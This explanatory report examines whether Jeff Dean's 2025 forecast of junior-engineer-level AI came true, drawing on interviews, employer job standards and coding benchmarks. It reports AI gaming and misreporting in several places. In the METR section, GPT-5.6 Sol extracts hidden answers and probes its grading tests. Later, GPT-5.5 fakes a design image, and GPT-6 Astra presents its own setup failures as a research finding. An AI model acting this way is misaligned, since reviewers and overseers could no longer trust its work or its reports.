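# Jeff Dean's 2025 prediction of AI at the level of a junior engineer within about a year

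## What exactly did Jeff Dean predict?

On 2 May 2025 Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, predicted that an AI able to work around the clock at the level of a junior engineer was "probably possible in the next year-ish". He was speaking in San Francisco at AI Ascent, an event that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital runs for people who build AI companies and models. The prediction took up a few lines of a talk mostly about hardware and training large models.

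Jeff Dean made the prediction in answer to an audience member who asked how far away we were from "an AI operating 24/7 at the level of a junior engineer", according to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*. "Not that far," Dean said, and people laughed. Bill Coughran, the Sequoia partner hosting the session, asked whether that meant six weeks or six years. Dean joked that years in AI pass like dog years, then said, "I will claim that's probably possible in the next year-ish."

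A machine-made extract from the podcast audio, *LIVE* (2025), has this sentence about 27 minutes in: "I think it's probably possible in the next year-ish." It has "I think" where the other version has the slightly more deliberate "I will claim". The rest of the sentence, including the forecast and its hedges, is the same in both.

### The speaker and the setting

Dean worked on the technology he was making predictions about and had a stake in it. He joined Google in 1999, led its AI work from 2018 to 2023 and then served as chief scientist until August 2026, when he left to run a start-up called DiscoveryLoop (Fore, 2026, *Ex-Google chief scientist tells Gen Z the trick is not to master*). At the time of the talk he was one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's family of AI models (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*). Google sells coding agents that run on those models. Logan Kilpatrick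 of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, later described the software behind its Antigravity agent as connecting Google's products (Sequoia Capital, *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*).

A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it open and change files, enter commands on a computer's command line and run tests. A person describes a task, such as fixing a bug. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program (often called a harness) carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time or cost. A chatbot that writes code but leaves the user to paste it in and test it is not an agent in this sense.

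The audience had reason to be interested. According to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025), more than 100 founders and researchers attended the event. Sonya Huang, another partner at the firm, told them that coding had reached "screaming product-market fit", meaning that customers were already keen to buy AI coding products.

Dean was hopeful about agents but measured. Coughran had said early in the session that some of what the industry called agents looked to him like vaporware (products that exist mainly in announcements). Dean replied that agents "can sort of do some things, but not most things". He saw a fairly clear path to improvement through more reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) and more experience of acting as an agent. He added that early products with large gaps could still be very useful. Coughran agreed that the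 technology seemed to be coming but continued to call it vaporware.

Coughran also asked whether Dean did any "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary words and letting a model write it. Dean had tried it a little and found that it worked surprisingly well. He then described a demonstration, shared in Google's internal chat rooms, in which Gemini turned an educational video into an interactive game. He said this produced something good about 30 percent of the time. By his own account, the technology at the time of his forecast also could not yet do most of what a person does at a computer.

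Just before the question about a junior engineer, Dean had described future office work. He imagined a person in charge of 50 agents, which would mostly do the right thing but would sometimes need to consult their manager about a choice. "How do I manage 50 virtual interns?" he asked, and said that it would be complicated. He was talking about work in general and set no date, but this was the closest he came in the talk to describing how he thought such systems would fit into a workplace.

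### What Dean's answer committed him to

An audience member supplied most of the specific content in his question, including the phrases "24/7" and "junior engineer". Dean accepted both phrases without defining them.

Dean himself supplied the date and the qualifiers. "Probably" means a chance above one half, without specifying how far above. "Possible" refers to what someone could build so, taken literally, it requires only one working system, even if few companies have adopted it. The "-ish" makes the deadline approximate. A full year ended on 2 May 2026. Allowing about three months for the "-ish" extends the deadline to the end of July 2026, and a model released after that is too late to count.

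Dean made the remark on stage in a joking exchange, so it is possible to read too much into its grammar. Perhaps by "possible" he just meant that it would happen. The "probably" is harder to dismiss, because he had just been offered a choice between six weeks and six years and could have named a date without it. That hedge also means a miss would not, by itself, prove his judgement bad, since someone who calls an event probable expects to be wrong some of the time.

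Neither speaker said "software", but the second questioner after this exchange made clear that it was the subject by asking what "the junior engineer inside a year" would take besides better code generation. Dean said a virtual engineer would have to know how to run tests and track down performance problems as well as write code. He expected such a system to learn a good deal by reading documentation and trying things out in virtual environments. He hedged here too, saying "I don't know how far it will take us," though he thought it would be pretty far.

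In the exchange, Dean said nothing about how many junior engineers companies would hire, how their pay would change, or whether an AI would take over a particular job on a team. "At the level of" could mean that an AI would do the tasks a junior engineer usually gets as well as a junior engineer does, or that it would do everything the job involves, including learning a codebase over months and knowing when to ask for help. Dean did not make clear in the talk which he meant. His remark about interns who need steering fits the first meaning better, but he was answering a different question.

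Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had made a bolder prediction in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he told investors an agent with the "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer" would arrive that year.

### How retellings changed the prediction

Within minutes, a questioner dropped Dean's "probably" and "-ish" and spoke of "the junior engineer inside a year". Sequoia Capital went further in its written summary of the talk, announcing a "bold prediction" that "we will have" AI systems at this level within a year. Dean had said only that such systems would probably be feasible by then. But the summary also leaves out "24/7", which makes the prediction easier to fulfil in that respect.

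Sequoia made the exchange more prominent than it had been at the event. The firm's web page for the talk is titled "the Coming Era of Virtual Engineers", while the podcast entry of 16 May 2025 was titled "the Coming Transformations in AI", according to *LIVE*. Anyone who learned of the prediction from the web page saw it presented as the talk's main message, without the earlier remarks about what agents could not do.

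A more serious change appeared in 2026, in Chinese accounts of an interview Dean gave at Startup School, an event of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦), in *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean* (2026), wrote for the financial news site Wallstreetcn that Dean had judged in May 2025 that AI had already reached the level of a junior engineer. In Zhang's transcript, the host describes Dean's view the same way. The newsletter writer Roger (2026), in *Jeff Dean:AI 創業的 1% 法則*, uses the same wording in the question from the host, Diana Hu, and again in a summary.

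That version cannot be right. In May 2025 Dean told his audience that agents could not do most things, and he predicted AI at the level of a junior engineer in about a year. Roger correctly describes this in the opening comment as a forecast made in 2025 about the AI of 2026. In Roger's text, Hu also asks how close the world has come to the prediction, which would be an odd question if AI had already reached that level. The same wording appears in two separate renderings of the question, so the mistake may have come from Hu, or from an English sentence so compressed that translators misread it.

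Dean was making a forecast, so checking it means examining the coding agents that people could use between May and July 2026. Anyone who mistakes it for a claim about the present would check it against the agents of spring 2025, and by Dean's own description of those agents, such a claim would have been wrong on the day he spoke.

### What Dean said later

In February 2026, nine months after the talk, Dean said in the Latent Space interview *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that coding tools had become vastly better than they were a year or two before. A software engineer could now delegate "pretty complex things" to them, he said. In his own use a year earlier, he had found Google's models acceptable on simpler coding tasks but poor on complicated ones. He said they had since improved dramatically and he was asking much more of them.

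Dean discussed the 50 interns again in that conversation, with more detail about how a person might manage them. He suggested that the agents could form small teams, so that the person dealt with five groups instead of 50 individuals. He did not think anyone had yet worked out when an agent should ask for guidance and when it should carry on alone. He said that some jobs call for frequent exchanges with the model, while others can go to an agent told to report back when it has finished.

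Dean put much of the responsibility on the person giving the instructions. If an engineer forgets to mention an important special case, or doesn't say that one part of a program has to be fast, the agent may well produce the wrong thing. Dean thought that people would have to become good at "crisply specifying things". He also suggested giving agents general written guides, such as a description of 20 techniques for keeping a system running when some of its machines fail. A human junior needs clear instructions too, so none of this counts against the prediction, but in the arrangement Dean described in February, an experienced engineer defines the work and an agent carries it out.

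Dean assessed the prediction in a Startup School interview that Y Combinator published on 30 July 2026, at the very end of the period that "year-ish" can reasonably cover. Both accounts of what he said are translations, so his exact English words may have been different. He told Hu that models had made great progress on long coding tasks and were now clearly quite capable. He said the prediction was fairly accurate (in Roger's translation) or basically right (in Zhang's), depending on how one defines a junior engineer.

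When Hu asked what he had underestimated, Dean said that models had learned to handle more complex tasks faster than he had expected. He said that agents were also becoming useful outside programming and could now run for days or weeks on some problems. His new prediction, for 2027, was that AI systems would increasingly run the experiments that improve AI systems.

In the same interview, Dean acknowledged that agents have weaknesses. In Roger's version, he said they sometimes stop after about ten interactions with their tools and perform worse when a task differs from their training. One remedy was what he called a skill, a file of written instructions for doing a kind of task, including which tools to use. Dean and his long-time colleague Sanjay Ghemawat had written one for speeding up basic Google software. It had the agent measure the speed, change the code, measure again and repeat,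 as the two of them would have done by hand. He said this seemed to work well for some problems. Google had also written skills for reviewing code and fetching logs with its internal tools, which a model would not otherwise be able to use properly.

Dean's verdict is weak evidence that the prediction came true. He was judging his own forecast while still at a company that sells the product, and he cited no test result or comparison with human engineers. His account of the weaknesses is more persuasive, since he had no commercial reason to volunteer it. The condition he attached to the verdict also matters. He had taken the phrase "junior engineer" from a stranger in the audience in 2025, and when he judged the result 15 months later, he still did not say what he meant by it.

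## What would an AI have to do to match a junior engineer?

Dean came closest to giving a test for his prediction in the last answer of the session, when he listed running tests and tracking down performance problems alongside writing code. According to the transcript in *LIVE*, he added that human engineers learn to use various tools for this work, typically with help from more experienced colleagues. He expected a virtual junior engineer to rely on documentation and its own trials, and did not suggest a replacement for the experienced colleagues.

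He also did not say how large a task the AI should manage, how much help it could have or how often it could fail. Employers have to decide these things for human engineers, and some publish their standards.

### What employers expect

Dropbox's *IC1 Software Engineer* describes the file-storage company's entry grade. The engineer carries out "defined tasks" with specific guidance from a manager or technical lead, and can find their way around a large codebase that someone else wrote. Their code should be well tested and free of glaring errors, but Dropbox accepts that there will be bugs in the design or in edge cases (unusual inputs and situations). So an agent that makes mistakes could still be at junior level if the program works in ordinary use.

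GitLab, which sells a platform for building software, has a similar grade called associate. In GitLab's *Engineering Career Framework*, associates deliver "small and moderate solutions" from clear requirements and review other people's code in their own area. But GitLab's *Associate Backend Engineer* also requires them to work on small features with "minimal guidance" and to have significant professional experience in the main programming language. Britain's Department for Education asks for much less. Its *Junior developer* lists enthusiasm to learn and an interest in software development, "ideally with some experience", among the essential requirements. An agent could easily meet one employer's standard and miss another's, so Dean had a point when he said in July 2026 that his verdict depended on the definition of a junior engineer.

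Dropbox expects junior engineers to ask questions when expectations are unclear and to go to their manager when they are stuck, and GitLab expects much the same. Dropbox also expects them to join on-call rotations, taking turns to respond when a service fails, and to raise concerns if they suspect that a service has got worse, which means noticing a problem that nobody has assigned to them.

Employers also expect juniors to grow. *Junior Developer*, a profile from the British professional body FEDIP, says that a junior developer "learns on the job". According to *Development plans*, from the digital agency dxw, juniors who come from a degree, a short training course or self-teaching spend their first six months learning the agency's technology and processes. Those who were apprentices there do paid client work immediately, so the time a junior needs to become productive can vary even within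 one company.

### The tasks or the whole job

Whether Dean was right depends on what "at the level of a junior engineer" means. It could mean that an agent can do a junior engineer's usual tasks, with a human reviewing the result, or that it can do the whole job, which also requires knowing when to ask questions and improving over months.

Most of Dean's answer fits the task reading. An afternoon is enough to find out whether an agent can run tests, use tools and track down slow code. The comparison is still fair if a human checks the result, since colleagues review a junior engineer's code too.

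His remark about learning from experienced colleagues and his hope that the system would "get better and better" fit better with reading the prediction as being about the job. But he may have meant that the laboratory would improve the system through training, which is how he had earlier expected agents to advance. A few minutes before, he had described a future kind of model that could add new parts and compress old ones, and called it "a much more organic continuous learning system than what we have today". He thought this would be hard to adopt because the existing approach worked so well. It seems unlikely that he was counting on agents that learn as employees do when he said "year-ish".

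Knowing when to ask for clarification falls partly under both readings. Dean has warned that vague instructions often lead an agent to produce the wrong thing. In Roger's version of the July 2026 interview, Dean added that a clever colleague who knows the background would ask first, and that agents sometimes do too. An agent that guesses wrong has failed at the task, however one judges the job. Dean's example of work that agents do extremely well was translating a program from one programming language to another. The old program and its tests specify almost everything, so the agent has little to ask about.

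The questioner's "24/7" goes beyond either reading, since no human junior works around the clock. It could mean only that the agent is available at any hour, as most online services are. It could also mean that the agent keeps doing useful work while nobody is watching, which is harder. That conflicts with employers' wish for juniors to ask questions when they should, because an agent that stops to ask one at two in the morning has to wait until someone wakes up.

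The choice of reading can change a forecast by years. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, said in October 2025 that the "year of agents" would more likely take a decade. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before, and in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) he attributed the difference to definitions, because Karpathy thought of an agent as something like an employee or intern you would hire.

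Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale and blogs as apenwarr, took a still broader view of the work in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026). To him, engineering means taking responsibility for deciding how likely a product may be to break and what to do when it does. He said that AI could not tell an engineer what users need, and that lines of code mattered much less. This may describe the profession well, but it is too demanding as a test of Dean's prediction, because many human juniors would fail it. FEDIP, for instance, wants junior developers to be aware of security but does not make them responsible for it.

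### Possible, on sale or in use

Even if people agree on what the prediction means, there are three separate questions: whether such an AI is possible, whether anyone can buy it, and whether firms use it in place of people. Dean predicted only that it would be possible. A product must also work on customers' own code at a price they will pay. Whether a firm then replaces people with it depends on many other things, such as how much managers trust it and how much software the firm wants to build.

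Hiring figures are a poor test of the prediction. A firm might stop hiring juniors because business is bad, or because its senior engineers get more done with agents, even if no agent could do a junior's job. Another firm might have excellent agents and keep hiring juniors because it will need senior engineers in five years.

Firms may also never try to put an agent in a junior engineer's job. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that when models failed to fit "human-shaped holes", people would "build around what the models can do" rather than give up. If so, agents could do a large share of junior work without any of them holding a junior's job.

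### Learning on the job

Reading the prediction as being about tasks leaves out one of the main reasons to hire junior engineers, that they become more useful with time. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, argued a month after Dean's talk that language models don't improve in this way. He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours building small tools from them for jobs such as tidying up transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at this work. His main complaint was that they began each session with the same abilities as before, whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

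Users can write better instructions, but Patel did not think this was a real substitute. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel said no child would learn the saxophone this way, however carefully the teacher refined the notes.

Patel acknowledged that models learn something within a session. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs in an essay they were drafting together, its later suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He thought software might be a partial exception, because so much of the work is text and a written summary can preserve more of it. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises long sessions so that it can continue, and Patel found that it would often then undo an optimisation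 they had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work. In a follow-up that December, Patel (2025) wrote that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a special training process for each small part of their job. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

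In a comment on Patel's June essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that something other than the inability to learn on the job was holding coding agents back. At the time, they could not match a human who had three hours for a software task, and he thought this was usually because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. If he was right, agents could come much closer to a junior engineer's level without learning on the job. But that inability matters more as agents get better at single tasks.

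Patel's objection is also weaker when the agent is compared with a recruit on their first day, who is a junior engineer but doesn't know the codebase either. The objection is stronger after six months, when dxw's recruit has learned the agency's systems and the agent has only what someone has written down for it.

### How much can written instructions replace?

Written instructions may be more useful in programming than in music. For example, Dean and Ghemawat wrote a skill file that has an agent repeatedly measure and change basic Google code. According to Roger, the two engineers themselves usually measure code with microbenchmarks, which are small timing tests of a single operation, such as filling a data structure. After a change, they might also run a wider set of tests or check how much of the processor's fast cache memory the code used.

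Dean recommended writing such files as a general method. The user gives a model real problems, sees where it fails and writes better guidance, which is much easier than changing the model's internal settings. Dean said that this setup keeps improving. The method is similar to Patel's saxophone lesson, but Dean reports some success with it. The agent in his example has an advantage because a timing test shows it after every attempt whether the change helped.

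Human engineers also learn partly from written advice. *Performance Hints* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2023) explains their principles for making software faster, with examples of real code changes, and they were still updating it in December 2025. An agent could therefore already read some of the wisdom that Dean said juniors get from experienced colleagues.

Still, the example is about as favourable as one could find, because two very experienced engineers wrote the instructions and the goal is a number. But Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #39*, guidance published with Google's open-source code libraries, advises engineers to have relatively low confidence that a benchmark gain will carry over to real use, where other programs compete for memory and processor time. An agent could follow every step and deliver an improvement that disappears in practice. A junior who made this mistake would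 probably be more careful next time, while the agent would need someone to notice the problem and add a line to the file.

Dean's reply leaves open who that someone would be. If senior engineers have to find and write down every lesson, they are doing much of the learning for the agent. An agent could keep its own notes, but it would have to judge correctly which of its attempts had worked, and Greenblatt listed reliable self-checking among the things AI still did worse than people in 2025. Dean does not seem to think the problem is solved, since Roger lists continual learning among the subjects Dean hoped other people would work on.

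### What evidence would count

Some of these requirements are much easier to test than others. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, can show whether an agent completes well-defined work. But Dean told Latent Space in February 2026 that public benchmarks are useful only for a while. Once scores reach about 95 percent, there is little more to gain from them, and answers or similar material may have leaked into the training data. Google therefore also uses private tests.

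Records of real work can fill some of the gaps, especially records of what happens to an agent's pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which a maintainer reviews and then merges or rejects. Finding out whether an agent learns requires following it on the same codebase for months.

| Requirement | Reading | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete small, well-defined tasks in an unfamiliar codebase | Task | Benchmark scores on real software tasks, preferably ones kept out of training data |
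| Write code that colleagues will accept | Task | Share of pull requests merged, and how much reviewers had to correct |
| Run tests and fix performance problems | Task | Trials in which the agent must find the fault itself, with gains confirmed in real use |
| Ask when instructions are unclear or work is stuck | Both | Trials with missing information, and records of when agents asked and when they guessed |
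| Keep working around the clock | Added by the questioner | Length of unattended runs, the useful work they produced and how often people stepped in |
| Learn a codebase and improve over months | Job | Results on one codebase over time, compared with a new recruit's, with and without skill files |

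## How did coding agents score on tests when the year was up?

At the deadline, the best coding agents had about an even chance of completing test tasks that take a skilled programmer more than a working day. When Dean spoke a year earlier, the best agents then had the same chance only on tasks of about two hours. Agents scored lower when people judged their work than when automatic tests did. They also failed most of the freelance projects in a test that covered much more than programming.

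### Which models count

In May 2025 the leading models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By 2 May 2026 the public could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had made available in April only to a restricted group of users. That model is still relevant because Dean predicted only that such an AI would be possible.

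Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within the three months allowed for "-ish". The Leodex news report *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* describes it as the first publicly available model of the Mythos class. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, too late to count.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of coding agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which the agent has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50 percent. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

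METR gets the human times by paying skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. For some tasks, it has no reliable times and uses estimates instead.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. It fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results to predict the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a human. The 50 percent time horizon is the human task time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

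A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, and the agent may finish them much faster than a person would. The agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks and isn't 50 percent on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were which could get a success rate well above 50 percent by giving GPT-5 the ones it does reliably.

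### A worked example

METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, which are much shorter. According to figures collected by a LessWrong user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR's original results for o3 were 92 minutes at 50 percent and 20 minutes at 80 percent. Those two points are enough to recover the whole curve. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *k* is the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

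p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

At the 80 percent horizon, success is four times as likely as failure. So (92 / 20)^k must equal 4, which makes *k* = ln 4 / ln 4.6, or about 0.91. Doubling a task's length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.9.

For a one-hour task, (60 / 92)^0.91 is about 0.68, so the predicted chance of success is 1 / 1.68, or 60 percent. For an eight-hour task, (480 / 92)^0.91 is about 4.5, so the predicted chance is 1 / 5.5, or 18 percent. By this estimate, one of the best models available in spring 2025 would have failed two in five one-hour tasks and more than four in five eight-hour tasks.

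The result is approximate because difficulty doesn't rise as smoothly as the formula assumes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. The formula's assumption holds fairly well outside that range, but the 20-minute point used to find *k* lies inside it.

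### How far the horizon had moved

METR later enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, which raised its estimate for o3 to about two hours. The table uses the larger set throughout.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
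| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026, restricted | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.6 includes a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026, after finding a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The original estimate was about 14 and a half hours. The figures for the three older models date from before the correction.

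The horizon grew about sixfold in the ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every four months. METR had already measured a similar rate, one doubling every 131 days, for models released since 2023. Dean's forecast therefore required only that a recent trend continue.

The numbers for 2026 are much less certain than those for 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote of Opus 4.6's result, "I don't take the specific number literally." Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task set has few very long tasks and that models had nearly exhausted it. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed humans on only five of them. When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

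The shortage of long tasks had been a problem before. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had just 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain, and ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in them could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in all the variations tested.

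Even so, the improvement over the year is clear. The bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, well above the top of the range for o3. Its reliability on short tasks is much less clear. Before the correction, METR put its 80 percent horizon at only 1 hour 3 minutes. On that estimate, it would still fail about one in five one-hour tasks, often enough for a team to notice.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it. An agent that does this at work could hand over a program that passes its tests but doesn't do what it was meant to do,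 so the reviewer would have to check more than the test results.

By late 2026, METR (2026) had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a new round of METR's tests in November. The new set has more open-ended and much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, though this is a researcher's job that few employers would give to a junior engineer.

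### Are METR's tasks like a junior engineer's?

METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that "a new hire or freelance contractor" with little or no knowledge of the project could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the codebase would probably be faster. METR's comparison fits a junior engineer's first weeks well, and it supports the task reading of Dean's prediction more than the job reading.

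A junior engineer would probably take longer on these tasks than the people METR timed, so in this respect the comparison understates how well the agents did. The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, and those who did the software tasks had more. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A task that METR lists at 12 hours could easily take a junior several days. But METR did not test juniors, and it calculates task lengths from successful attempts, so its time horizons can't show how often a junior would have failed the tasks that the agent failed.

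In other respects the tasks are easier than a job. METR designed them to be self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scorable. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Employers also expect juniors to ask when a request is unclear, which clearly specified tasks hardly test.

### Fixing bugs in real projects

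SWE-bench Verified is closer to a junior engineer's usual assignments. Its 500 tasks are based on bugs that people had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the original bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works. The research group Epoch AI describes the bugs as mostly simple ones in well-known projects.

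Estimates of the best score in spring 2025 range from about 50 percent (METR) to about 64 percent (a comment on tdo's figures). Differences in the harness may explain some of the gap. By February 2026 the record was 80.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In June, the company blog Digital Applied (2026) reported a public leaderboard score of 95 percent for Claude Fable 5. Taken at face value, this score would mean that agents had almost mastered simple bug fixing by the deadline.

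OpenAI had stopped reporting its own scores by then because it thought the scores no longer measured ability. The projects are public, so their fixes can end up in models' training data. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one bug from a short hint. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced an exact fix, including the correct line numbers, from only the task's identification number. Every model OpenAI checked had memorised at least some of the material.

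OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, so a good engineer could fix the bug and still fail. Such faults favor models trained on the original fixes, which can reproduce details like the name from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent in June 2026, when GPT-5.5's score was 58.6 percent, according to Leodex. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

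Some broken tasks reject correct work, and others accept incomplete work. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70 percent. To reach 80.3 percent, Fable 5 must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, and those passes prove little. Such faults can't easily explain so large a rise over eight months, but by late 2026 neither benchmark could establish how close agents were to a perfect score.

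### Would maintainers accept the code?

A junior engineer's code has to pass the tests, and a colleague also has to accept it. To see how much difference this second requirement makes, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests written by AI. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They could either accept it or request changes and give their main reason for the request.

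Reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted 68 percent of these. METR therefore treated 68 percent as a full score, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50 percent.

Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the original problem. The tasks were also small, with human fixes changing only about 17 lines on average.

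The result is weaker evidence against Dean's prediction than it seems. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a change after the first review. It would not be unusual for reviewers to send back half of a junior engineer's first versions, especially in an unfamiliar project. METR thought better instructions could probably fix many of the problems, and did not claim that agents were unable to pass review. The maintainers also reviewed the changes without their usual automatic checks, although METR did not require the agents to write tests.

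The study is also too old to show what agents could do at the deadline. The newest of its five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. By then the faults were already less serious. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but many of the extra passes failed on code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 probably made further progress, but a high SWE-bench score doesn't show how much.

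### Tests closer to paid work

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects, most outside software. The projects cover architecture, product design, animation and audio, as well as data analysis and web applications. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

The index was released in autumn 2025, after Dean spoke, and the best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 4.17 percent and Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent. The centre, which developed the index with Scale Labs, gave each agent up to 24 hours and had a second agent criticise its drafts. The best score rose sixfold in less than a year, but the best agent still failed about five projects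 in six.

Many of those failures have little to do with programming. One project was to produce a new engagement ring design, with a 3D model and realistic images. A junior software engineer would probably fail that one too. Agents also did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. METR's time horizon depends on agents succeeding less often at longer tasks, a pattern that holds much better within coding.

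The index gives another reason to distrust automatic scoring. The centre built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, while human judges had scored it at 6.3 percent. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was crude. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D model and inspect it, which AI judges were not good at.

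Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, planning research projects, coding and data analysis. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space for their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing, and it then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

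The November round included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

Both rounds used models from after the deadline, so agents in July 2026 would probably have done no better. But Epoch applied the standard of a research organisation, where much of the work depends on choosing good questions and noticing what matters in the results. Junior engineers mostly get their questions from someone else, and the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch had kept that task, the claim that models failed at everything might not have been true.

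## How did coding agents do in real software work, and could they run around the clock?

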